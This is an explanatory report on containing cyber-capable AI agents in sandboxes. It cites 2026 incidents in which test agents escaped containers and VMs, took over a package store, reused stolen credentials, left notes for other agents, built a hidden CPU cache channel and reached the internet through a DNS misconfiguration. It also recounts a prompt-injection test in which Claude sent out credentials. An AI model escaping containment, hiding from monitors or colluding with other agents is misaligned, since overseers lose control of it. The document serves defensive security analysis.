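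A second piece of evidence came from OpenAI in October. The company had red-teamed its own training environment by setting teams of its most cyber-capable agents to attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped hardened virtual machines. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, OpenAI gave them the code and configuration details of isolated copies of its infrastructure. This helped the agents, and an agent in an ordinary training run would know less.

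OpenAI's result also counts against the strongest version of the argument. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the agents had found zero-days and virtual machine escapes, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The individual barriers had flaws, but an agent that got past one still faced others. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own defences, and Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all of the fixes.

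### Patch delay

An agent doesn't need a zero-day to escape a sandbox that is behind on its updates. The software's developers first fix their code, then the operating system's distributor adapts the fix to the older version it maintains (backporting), and finally the operator installs the update and restarts the machine. Each stage takes time, and a distributor may skip a fix if nobody has recognised that it closes a security flaw.

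The delay used to be less dangerous because skilled attackers also needed time to study the flaw and write an attack that worked on the target. SandboxEscapeBench shows that agents can now do much of this work for documented flaws in containers. Trail of Bits concludes that the backporting cycle is "simply too long" and that operators should treat an older operating system as vulnerable unless it receives fixes straight from the developers. The firm now regards rapid updates as a requirement.

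InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) draws a moderate conclusion from the same test, recommending a minimal attack surface and faster patching, which would keep the virtual machine in use. Marchand and colleagues likewise recommend careful configuration and prompt updates for containers, and advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

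All of this helps only with flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. Defenders can use agents to find more flaws, and OpenAI says it contributed fixes to open-source software after its red-teaming. OpenAI can protect its own machines at once, but other operators must wait for the update, and in the meantime anyone who reads the published fix can see where the flaw was. More discoveries could therefore make operators who are slow to update less safe, even though the software improves.

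### Repeated attempts

Even a small chance of escape adds up over repeated runs. If the runs are independent, a 5% chance of escape per run means about a 92% chance of at least one escape in 50 runs. The table shows how quickly smaller chances add up.

| Chance of escape per run | 10 runs | 50 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |

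Real projects can be much larger than this. Anthropic's first review of its cyber evaluations covered 141,006 runs. Even if the chance of escape were 1 in 100,000 per run, the chance of at least one escape across that many runs would be 76%.

By the same arithmetic, a short test can prove little. SandboxEscapeBench reported that when a model failed a task five times out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate reached 43%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row. That is affordable at $1 a run, but the result would apply only to that model, sandbox and token budget.

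SandboxEscapeBench gives good reason to doubt that runs are independent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in about 40% of their level 3 runs. If each run had an independent 40% chance of success, five runs per task should have been enough to solve six or seven of the seven tasks at least once. Instead, both models solved the same three tasks almost every time and never solved the other four. More attempts at the same budget might not have helped them on those four tasks, though Mythos Preview later solved all four.

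Repetition matters most when an agent's skill is close to what an escape requires. Extra runs make little difference for an agent far below that level, which can fail a thousand times, or for one far above it, which needs only one run. For an agent in between, the number of runs the operator allows can decide whether it escapes. Marchand and colleagues found that the best way for agents to spend a fixed budget also depended on the task. On some tasks, nearly all the successful runs used about the same number of tokens, so one long attempt was better than several short ones. On others, successful runs varied widely in length, which favoured many separate attempts.

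### The remedy: a physically separate site

If any software boundary may fail, the obvious remedy is containment that doesn't depend on software. Several experts called for this after the Hugging Face breach. In *What went wrong*, Gold reported that Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thought companies should sandbox their test models more aggressively. Ji said this might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug in to its network, instead of running tests through the cloud. She also wanted companies to be able to cut a model's network access by hand during risky tests.

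Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reports similar views in the security industry. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, said an air gap "kind of isn't optional anymore", and Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said developers should definitely consider one. Both work for companies that sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in stronger measures. Ji has no such interest, and her proposal is more modest, because engineers who plug in at the site could still be using its internal network.

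OpenAI's experience in the autumn supports the proposal more strongly than the July breach alone. After that breach, the company removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models but kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. On 20 September a model exploited a misconfiguration and got out anyway, and OpenAI paused its frontier training until 1 October. When its red-teaming agents examined the services still connected, they found flaws in "almost every one" that gave the agents limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network restrictions.

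An air gap would have removed those connections instead of defending them, but OpenAI did not use one. Diario TI reports that the company's training environment still has some links to outside networks because staff need them to run and monitor experiments.

### What separation costs

The largest drawback is the disruption to researchers' work. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said cutting the servers off from the internet would practically require research teams to live inside the data centres, "in Iowa or wherever". In September, an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI made a related point in reply to the many people who had told the company to simply unplug its models. Training draws on many resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. If they all had to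 travel to a closed site, or send someone else with their changes, each small correction could take days.

Adler also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for one company acting alone. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Gold that companies have a strong incentive to do without security controls unless their competitors have them too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledges that the company's current requirements already slow the release of models, and those requirements do not include an air gap.

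Agents at an isolated site also lose access to outside software packages and documentation, so they may fail at tasks they could otherwise do, and a test may underestimate them. SandboxEscapeBench had no web search tool, and Marchand and colleagues say that agents with one might score higher. A developer who tests a model at an isolated site and later releases it with full internet access could therefore be relying on a score that is too low. Patch delay is also longer at an isolated site, because somebody has to carry security updates in.

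Some designs try to get part of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. *Airlock* (2026), from Imperial College London, pairs each agent's virtual machine with a second one that handles all its network traffic and file storage. Processor hardware isolates the two from each other and from the host, and the second machine keeps enforcing its rules even if the agent takes over the first. In tests, file access and the exchange of small messages each slowed by less than 15%, while the network's capacity for large transfers fell by half or more. The researchers expect this to have a limited effect on typical agent tasks. These slowdowns are far less disruptive than relocating a research team, but the tests measured only speed, and the second machine still runs software that a skilled agent could attack.

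### Access that nobody needed

Some security specialists reply that these drawbacks are overstated because developers gave agents access that the work didn't require. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that the package store in OpenAI's July tests was "entirely unnecessary" as a way to download software. An agent could instead send requests to people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would place the packages in a location that the agent could read but not change. Keirstead added that high-security tests normally surround the environment with a data diode, a hardware device that lets data through in only one direction. A diode that admits only incoming data would let an agent receive packages but not send anything out through the same link.

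Researchers have already applied this principle in dangerous experiments. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes tests of agents that attack machines and copy themselves. The researchers confined the agents to virtual machines and blocked outgoing traffic by default. When an agent tried to download a package, a proxy imitated a working internet connection but served only copies the researchers had stored beforehand. This let the agents install what they needed, although they could still try to attack the proxy.

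OpenAI eventually accepted much of this reply. It now trains frontier models in what it calls an offline world, a large indexed collection of stored web pages where agents can practise searching, browsing and using applications. OpenAI says, according to ETV Bharat, that training and most testing do not need the internet. Anthropic made a similar move at about the same time. The New Indian Express's *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic began restricting internet access for its newest models, and Clubic reports that it cut internet access from all its internal evaluations.

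Despite the change, live access may have had some value. OpenAI had to build a substitute for the web, which a small laboratory might not be able to afford, and stored pages can't reproduce a website that changes in response to what an agent does. But OpenAI had allowed its agents to reach a package store that fetched software from the internet, and it now considers most of its tests possible without any live connection. For those tests, at least, cutting the connection is much less disruptive than Adler's picture of researchers living in a data centre suggests. The full disruption falls on a smaller group of tests that measure the agent's ability to deal with live systems.

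## The case that well-built isolation can still hold

Several of the 2026 escapes depended on something a careful operator could have changed. Anthropic's test machines had an internet connection nobody had noticed. Meta's Muse Spark model breached an outside company because of a similar testing error, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report. OpenAI had not patched the kernel flaw that its agents used on 19 July, and Keirstead thought its package store was unnecessary. People who still trust isolation conclude that these particular sandboxes were faulty and that a small, closed and up-to-date one would have held.

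Some of the people most worried about AI accept part of this argument. InfoCom describes an open letter with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The letter blames the models' behaviour but also treats the breaches as failures of basic security that safer test environments could have prevented. It calls on developers to start by disconnecting models with hacking skills from the internet by default, which would make little sense if isolation could not work.

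In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, Rob Whiteley, chief executive of Coder, argues more bluntly that many sandboxes are poorly built and therefore easy to escape, and that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. Coder sells software for running development environments, including those for AI coding agents, so Whiteley gains if readers believe that good sandboxes work.

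Whiteley uses the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scheme from March 2026, to tell good sandboxes from bad ones. It scores the strength of each of a sandbox's seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, permitted actions and logging.

| Score | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A convention that the agent can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the agent cannot bypass from inside, but that an operator could reconfigure |
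| 3 | The kernel, with no way to undo the limit once it applies |
| 4 | The protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox |

Whiteley gives OpenAI's network layer a 2 and its credentials a 0 or 1. He leaves separation from the host unscored because he found no description of the mechanism, although OpenAI's August report says the agents ran in containers. The kernel features that containers rely on score a 3, but agents got out of containers on 9 July and 19 July. The scale grades the kind of enforcement, not flaws in the code that enforces it.

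Whiteley offers no evidence that sandboxes with higher scores suffer fewer escapes, and he acknowledges that nearly all the scores for the 26 listed products come from documentation rather than hands-on testing. Rashidi surveyed 39 research papers and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on a shared benchmark.

The security researcher Thomas Ptacek went further than Whiteley, saying that a 2025 open-weights model with good attack tooling could have made this kind of escape. He said people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes (quoted in Willison, 2026). He may be right about most company networks. But OpenAI's agents needed several unknown flaws, and one such model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded in only 16% of its runs on SandboxEscapeBench, which tests only known flaws. The benchmark didn't include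 the specialised tooling Ptacek had in mind, so his claim remains untested.

### A permitted service with unknown flaws

Anthropic's incidents fit the misconfiguration argument easily, because its models didn't have to break through anything. OpenAI's case is harder to fit. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes two quite different failures in it. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, points out that the agents used a chain of zero-days to get through the package store, their only permitted way out. When OpenAI later rebuilt the store, it left a flaw in the underlying Linux kernel that had been published weeks earlier.

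The kernel flaw is an ordinary case of late patching, so it supports Whiteley's argument. The zero-days do not support it in the same way, because OpenAI could not have patched flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's design still determined how much those flaws mattered. The store was a large commercial product with many features and its own connection to the internet. Blocking the parts that contained the known flaw did not help for long, because that left a large amount of other code open to attack. The read-only location that Keirstead suggested would have met much the same need with far less code to attack.

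In *deepy s shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer deepy similarly thinks that escaping both gVisor and a hypervisor is much harder than finding a bug in a proxy service, and would therefore give agents only services with no internet connection. Such a service could still have flaws that let agents leave messages for one another, but deepy expects a good read-only design to make this easy to prevent or limit.

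The Hugging Face breach was mostly a result of bad design, though of a kind common in well-run companies. It also reflects a limit of software, since any service that interprets an agent's requests gives the agent something to attack. A simpler service greatly reduces that risk but does not remove it.

### What good construction involves

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* shows what "well-built" can mean in practice. The company's AI red team, which attacks NVIDIA's products to find weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents. Operators should block network access to arbitrary sites, stop the agent from writing files outside its workspace, and stop it from changing configuration files anywhere, because programs outside the sandbox often act on those files.

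NVIDIA lists a separate kernel only among its further recommendations. That ordering suits the threat NVIDIA had in mind, a helpful agent that follows malicious instructions planted in a file or web page. A separate kernel matters more when the agent has expert hacking skill, because it may be able to attack a shared kernel directly.

NVIDIA also recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's reach. Anthropic points out, in an overview of its own sandboxes that Willison discusses, that even an inventive agent cannot leak a credential that never enters the sandbox. Deno, a maker of software tools, sells a sandbox in which the agent sees only a placeholder, and a proxy outside swaps in the real credential when a request goes to an approved address. The agent can still misuse the credential through the proxy, but it cannot copy the credential and use it elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did with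 the Hugging Face credentials they found.

### Why a small boundary differs in kind

Reducing a boundary's attack surface can greatly increase the protection it provides. Suppose that exploitable flaws occur independently and in proportion to the amount of code. A boundary with m flaws on average then has a probability of e^−m of containing none.

| Average number of exploitable flaws | Chance that there are none |
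|---|---|
| 50 | Practically zero |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 95% |

Each row has a tenth of the reachable code of the row above. These averages are hypothetical, and nobody knows the true figure for any real sandbox, but they show that removing enough code turns a near-certainty that the boundary is flawed into a good chance that it has no flaws. A boundary with 50 flaws protects only until somebody finds one, so its strength depends entirely on the attacker's skill and budget. If there are no flaws to find, neither greater skill nor more attempts will get an attacker through.

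This is consistent with the August trial by Trail of Bits, in which an agent escaped an ordinary virtual machine but not a purpose-built micro-VM. Schneier quotes the firm's explanation that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface, and that even a harmless feature such as a display gives an agent more code to exploit. He cites the trial as evidence that virtual machines won't contain agents, but the explanation he quotes supports a narrower conclusion, that virtual machines with many features won't.

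Shrinking an isolation boundary may not reduce its flaws quite in proportion, because the code that remains after a designer removes the optional parts tends to be the difficult code, such as memory management. Even a small boundary such as a micro-VM still depends on the host's kernel and processor.

### The race to find flaws

Defenders can search a boundary for flaws with the same models that attackers use. They have some advantages, because they know the design, can start before release and can protect every user with one fix. But they have to find every flaw that an agent can reach, whereas the agent needs only one. That is hopeless in tens of millions of lines of code. In a small boundary, they might eventually fix every flaw, or leave only ones that would take years to find.

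Comparing two independent searches for flaws can show whether that point is near. Suppose a vendor knows of 40 flaws, and an independent team then finds 10, of which 8 are already on the vendor's list. This suggests the vendor knows of about 80% of the flaws, so the total is probably around 40 / 0.8 = 50. This estimate is too low if the vendor and the team both find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, which is likely.

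Some overlap of this kind appeared at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays researchers to demonstrate unreported flaws. Rashidi reports that contestants found flaws in all three coding agents in the contest, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex relied on flaws that someone had already reported to the vendor. If the supply of flaws were endless, independent searchers would rarely find the same ones. Still, the contest as a whole paid $1,298,250 for 47 unique zero-days, so the supply had not run out.

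Defenders can win this race only under several conditions, one of which is that developers add new flaws slowly. Suppose developers add two exploitable flaws to a product each month, and defenders find and fix 10% of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws then settles at 2 / 0.10 = 20. Better models might double the rate of discovery, but that would reduce the number only to 10. If developers stop adding code, the number halves roughly every seven months at the original 10% rate. Even this is optimistic, because the remaining flaws get harder to find. A sandbox that rarely changes is therefore a much better candidate for exhaustive search than one that gains features every month.

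Fixes must also reach machines before attacks do. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released fixes for two flaws that let attackers run their own code on a server. According to Willison, somebody had leaked details during the disclosure process, and working attacks had been circulating since the night before. Operators who installed the update immediately had therefore still been exposed overnight.

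A third condition is that defenders have access to models as capable as the one they are containing. A company that tests a new model usually has a sandbox that earlier models have searched for flaws. The new model may find flaws that they missed, which is one reason for testing it. Defenders could use the new model to search the sandbox first, but they would need somewhere safe to run it.

### Proofs that cover every attacker

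Searching for flaws cannot show that none remain. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites Copy Fail, a recently disclosed flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade. In formal verification, engineers write a specification, a mathematical description of what the program may do, and prove that the code meets it. A computer checks each step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, including those no human expert would think of, so the result doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

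The best-known example is seL4, a very small kernel (a "microkernel") that leaves jobs such as handling files and devices to ordinary programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification describes. The proof rules out whole classes of flaw in that code, including the memory errors behind many kernel attacks. Later proofs showed that, in a correctly configured system, seL4 stops programs from reading or changing data without authorization.

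The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, and that the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written low-level code behaved as expected. Later work removed the compiler assumption for some processors. The proofs apply only to particular processors and configurations, and the proof about reading data does not cover leaks through timing.

seL4 is also not a complete sandbox. An agent that needs ordinary Linux tools would have to run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, with another program to imitate the machine's devices. That program is outside the proof, although seL4 can limit what it reaches if an agent takes it over.

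Moon and Varshney apply the same method one level up, to the agentic framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file or sending a request. They verified PocketFlow, a very small framework, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. As far as they know, this was the first such verification of an agentic framework. They assume the model may take any action that the framework's interface can express, in any order, and the proof has to hold in every case.

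The proof compares an abstract model of safe behaviour, M, with the working program, I. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) judges each step by its starting state s, the agent's action a, the external effect e and the resulting state s′. The researchers first prove that M obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions. They then prove three things about how I relates to M:

1. The two start in corresponding states.
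2. Whenever I takes a step from a corresponding state, M can take a matching step with the same action, a corresponding effect and a corresponding result.
3. If M's step obeys its policy, the matching step of I obeys the real policy.

By induction, every step of I obeys the policy. The first step of I matches a safe step of M, so it is safe too, and it leaves I and M in corresponding states. The same reasoning then applies to the second step, and so on. The proof does not refer to the agent's intelligence, training or honesty.

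The guarantee assumes effect exclusivity, meaning that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified interface. People also have to trust the policy itself, the match between modelled and real effects, the Dafny tools, and a small piece of code that feeds in the model's choices. The guarantee does not cover flaws in the operating system, the hardware or the Python runtime, and Moon and Varshney recommend putting a conventional sandbox underneath.

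Effect exclusivity is a reasonable assumption for an agent with a short list of actions, such as looking up an order and issuing a refund. It fits a cyber test poorly, because the agent needs a command line. If the agent is permitted to run commands, a single command can do thousands of things without going through the interface. The operator would have to remove the command line or rely on the sandbox below it, which has no such proof.

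The work of writing specifications and proofs by hand has also limited formal verification. Moon and Varshney had language models write both, and withheld information from the models to keep them from writing specifications that the code would trivially satisfy. If this works for larger programs, defenders could get proofs for more of the software around an agent. But they tested it on PocketFlow, which is tiny, and a hypervisor would be far harder to verify.

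### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that code meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong, and a verified program would still enforce it. Every enforcement mechanism that Rashidi reviewed depends on a correct policy, and none deals with mistakes in it. Such mistakes are common. One study in the survey collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass.

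Policies can also be too coarse. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent that was allowed to use a gym's booking system but had no rule about whose reservations it could act on. A sandbox can limit which systems an agent reaches, but somebody has to decide separately what the agent may do in them.

Hardware is another problem, because proofs usually assume the processor behaves exactly as its manual describes. Real processors have flaws, and programs that share one can affect each other's timing. An agent might use these timing effects as a side channel to pass information across a boundary even when the boundary's software is correct. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that agents in separate micro-VMs communicated through the hardware they shared, although in most tests OpenAI had pointed them to the channel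 or given them a method. Giving each agent its own computer would remove this kind of sharing but cost much more.

Finally, programs outside the sandbox may trust what the agent produces inside it. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges this problem in the company's coding agent. The agent can write to the user's project folder, and the user's editor may later run something from that folder outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox has worked as designed. Anthropic overlooked a similar weakness in its own products. The sandbox allowed access to Anthropic's file service, and an agent could have used that service to send data out.

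### Guillotine

Most hypervisors were designed to keep cloud customers apart, not to contain a program that studies the hypervisor to defeat it. In 2025, James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed Guillotine, a hypervisor designed to contain such a program. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre that Mickens directs, describes it as air-gapped and hardware-enforced, with fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant.

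Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, reproduces an abstract by researchers who worry that a hostile model might examine the hypervisor or the hardware beneath it and use what it learns to take control later. They would therefore design the hypervisor together with its processors, memory, network cards and storage, to close side channels and give the model less to examine. This addresses two of the gaps in software proofs, but it would require different hardware from what data centres use now.

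Guillotine also includes physical fail-safes in case its other defences fail. A mechanical device could disconnect the network cables, or operators could flood the data centre to destroy the model. An agent that has taken over the software cannot use it to reconnect a cable. But someone or something has to trigger the disconnection in time, and OpenAI's responders took hours to act on the alert of 19 July. Disconnection also has no effect on copies of the model or credentials that have already left the data centre.

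Guillotine is a proposal, and its abstract reports no prototype or test. Engineers have built some related parts separately. Micro-VMs run at large scale in commercial clouds, seL4 is in use, and Airlock's hardware-protected traffic filter has a working design. None of these is the specially designed hardware that Guillotine calls for. The proposal usefully lists what a designer would have to deal with, but it doesn't yet show that such a system would hold.

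### Agents that have to communicate

Green raises a problem that better isolation may not solve. The notes that OpenAI's agents left in the package store changed what other agents did. In a passage Willison quotes, Green sees in this the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines. One half is a message that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the message on. He thinks personal assistants with access to email, Slack and shared documents would provide both halves too. OpenAI's own researchers have shown that models will pass on such self-replicating instructions, though Green says nobody has yet seen them spread outside tests.

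A worm like this would travel through messages that the agents are supposed to read and send, so it would not need a flaw in any kernel or hypervisor. In a test environment, the operator can often remove the shared service or make it read-only. But a personal assistant would be useless if it could not read or send messages, so its sandbox has to let through the messages that carry the attack.

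## The case for several independent barriers

An operator can rarely prove that a sandbox has no exploitable flaws, so many security engineers plan for it to fail. Defence in depth means arranging several barriers so that the failure of one does not disable the others. An agent then has to get past all of them before anyone notices and stops it.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI warned operators in its August report not to assume that any single control is fully robust. It recommended overlapping, independent controls to prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage. In November, OpenAI added that the breach had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

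Adding barriers helps much less if a single failure lets an agent bypass several of them. OpenAI's July set-up had containers, a virtual machine and network controls, but all of them let traffic through to the package store, and agents that took over the store reached the internet.

### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI planned its new research environment assuming that agents may take over a sandbox, a supporting service or even a whole cluster of machines. The table lists the main changes alongside the July events that prompted them.

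| Layer | What OpenAI changed | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines | Agents broke out of their containers |
| Network, at the sandbox | Each sandbox can reach only a short list of destinations | Agents reached the internet through a permitted service |
| Network, at the cluster | Separate firewalls enforce the limits again around the whole group of machines | Agents with administrator access changed OpenAI's network set-up |
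| Shared services | OpenAI removes, restricts or replaces services that agents can reach | Agents took over the package store |
| Detection | Sensors on host machines, alarms on network traffic, and tripwires | Staff missed or misjudged early signs |
| Shutdown | Responders can stop runs by type of agent, workload or task | Runs continued for hours after an alert |

The cluster firewalls help only if an agent cannot reconfigure them. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud systems, which may have exposed some internal infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. Without such controls, one stolen administrator credential might open both the sandbox firewall and the cluster firewall.

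A tripwire is a trap for intruders, such as a fake password that no legitimate program has any reason to use. An attempt to use it is a strong sign of trouble. OpenAI also runs automated probes to check that its controls are working.

The shutdown tools have improved since August. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

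OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described new network controls that should prevent any single compromise from giving an agent unauthorised internet access. The controls fell short on 20 September, when one misconfigured service gave an agent limited access. The service was DNS, which translates website names into network addresses. According to Diario TI, the agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post, and when its search tool returned nothing useful, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot.

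OpenAI responded by adding two separate blocks. The company says either one would have prevented the outside access, according to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, an Israeli news report. The agent had therefore found a route with only one effective barrier, even though OpenAI had spent two months strengthening the environment. Operators have to check that every route out, including obscure ones, has independent barriers.

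### How Anthropic contains Claude in its products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a different design for each of three products. On claude.ai, the chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last only for the session.

Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's computer. Anthropic originally relied on users to approve risky actions, but they approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses the operating system's controls. Claude can read files, but it can write only in the project folder and has no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. OpenAI says Codex similarly restricts commands in the user's existing environment instead of moving them to a virtual machine.

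Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine because Anthropic does not expect those users to judge technical commands. The virtual machine can access little of the computer beyond a folder the user selects, and the user's credentials stay outside it. Four of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms depend on the kernel inside the virtual machine, so an agent that took over that kernel could defeat all four at once. The other two operate outside the kernel and would survive. Against a skilled agent, the four therefore count as one barrier, so Cowork has at most three independent ones.

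Anthropic also found that the same deception can get past both a person and a model. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. A block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the transfers even though both the employee and Claude accepted the instructions as legitimate.

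These products run models with their safeguards in place, so they are an easier case than OpenAI's research environment. In July, Anthropic found that it had also taken less care with its partner's test machines.

### The mathematics of shared failure

Suppose an agent faces two barriers, and each fails in a given run with probability p. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same run with probability p². When p is 1%, that is 1 in 10,000.

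Now suppose that a share β of each barrier's failures comes from a cause that defeats both, such as a stolen administrator password. Reliability engineers use a calculation of this kind, called the beta-factor model, for backup equipment that can fail for the same reason as the equipment it backs up. The shared cause occurs with probability βp. Each barrier also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p, and both do so in the same run with probability ((1 − β)p)². The chance that both barriers fail is then approximately

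βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, an escape is about 11 times as likely as with independent barriers.

| p | β | Chance that both fail in one run | Chance of at least one escape in 1,200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.0001 | 11% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 21% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.0011 | 73% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.0030 | 97% |
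| 5% | 0 | 0.0025 | 95% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.0070 | over 99.9% |

These values of p and β are illustrative, not measurements of any real sandbox, and the last column assumes that runs are independent. For other small values too, shared causes contribute more to joint failures than coincidence does once β is larger than about p. Independence between barriers therefore matters more as each barrier improves, because two excellent barriers will almost never fail together by chance.

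The formula also assumes that the operator restores both barriers after every run. If an agent gets past the inner barrier and leaves something behind that lets later agents through, those agents only have to get past the outer one. With p = 1% and no shared causes, the chance of at least one escape in 1,200 runs then rises from 11% to over 99.9%, because the two failures no longer have to happen in the same run. OpenAI's agents did leave such material for one another in July. Clearing the sandbox between runs and detecting when the inner barrier has failed can matter as much as the strength of either barrier.

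### What barriers have in common

A diagram doesn't show the value of β, but an operator can check each pair of barriers for a single failure that would remove both. The most common one is a failure of the kernel. Alex Zenla, chief technology officer of Edera, points out in LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* that a serious flaw in the Linux kernel can undermine a container along with its system-call filters and access rules. Edera sells hypervisor-based isolation, so it benefits from this argument, but the technical point is sound. Even with three extra kernel-based protections, a container may still fail because of one kernel flaw.

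CoSAI (2026) describes a test of nine frontier models against a sandbox that combined file restrictions, Docker's network isolation and a system-call filter. Some models got past the filter because of a configuration mistake that the kernel's documentation had warned about for a decade. The sandbox had to permit only one connection, to the service that ran the model. None of the three protections closed that connection, and these models then used it to reach the internet.

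Credentials can also connect barriers that look separate. OpenAI isolated its workloads from one another, but they shared credentials for the package store. Those credentials let agents meet there and, in June, gave them a starting point for taking over the store.

A single administrator account may control the sandbox, the firewall and the monitoring, so an agent that gained access to it could disable all three. To keep these barriers independent, an operator would need a separate account for each, held on a system that an agent cannot reach from the systems holding the other accounts.

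Two barriers may also depend on the same supplier or the same underlying code. After its red-teaming in the autumn, OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of the Linux kernel, gVisor, Docker's Moby and Kata Containers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. An operator could combine gVisor with Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines, and appear to have two unrelated products, but both normally run on a Linux host. Both barriers can also fail together if the same staff configure them from the same mistaken instructions. A single misunderstanding led both Anthropic and its testing partner, a separate company, to believe that the internet was blocked.

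### How rising skill affects p and β

A more skilled agent can exploit more flaws, so p almost certainly rises with skill. The effect on β is less clear. A beginner usually gets out through a gross mistake in the containment, which often affects several barriers at once. An expert can also find separate flaws in separate barriers, which adds independent failures and reduces the share that barriers have in common.

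But an expert can look for whatever the barriers share and attack that first. OpenAI now assumes that models may attack the systems that manage its security controls, and recommends extra protection for those systems. A skilled agent that targets them raises β, because one successful attack can remove several barriers.

Shared failures can become more common even if β falls. Suppose a more skilled agent raises p from 1% to 5% while β drops from 10% to 5%. The chance of a shared failure, βp, rises from 0.001 to 0.0025, and the chance that both barriers fail rises from about 0.0011 to 0.0048. An operator therefore cannot offset rising skill just by adding a second barrier of the same strength. It also has to remove shared causes of failure or stop the agent between one barrier and the next.

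### Delay as protection

A barrier can be useful even if a skilled agent will eventually get through it. Safe-makers accept this, and they sell safes rated by how many minutes they resist an expert with tools. For an agent, the requirement is that

time to get through the remaining barriers > time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

Shared failures also give defenders less time. If one stolen credential opens two barriers, defenders lose the time the agent would have spent on the second.

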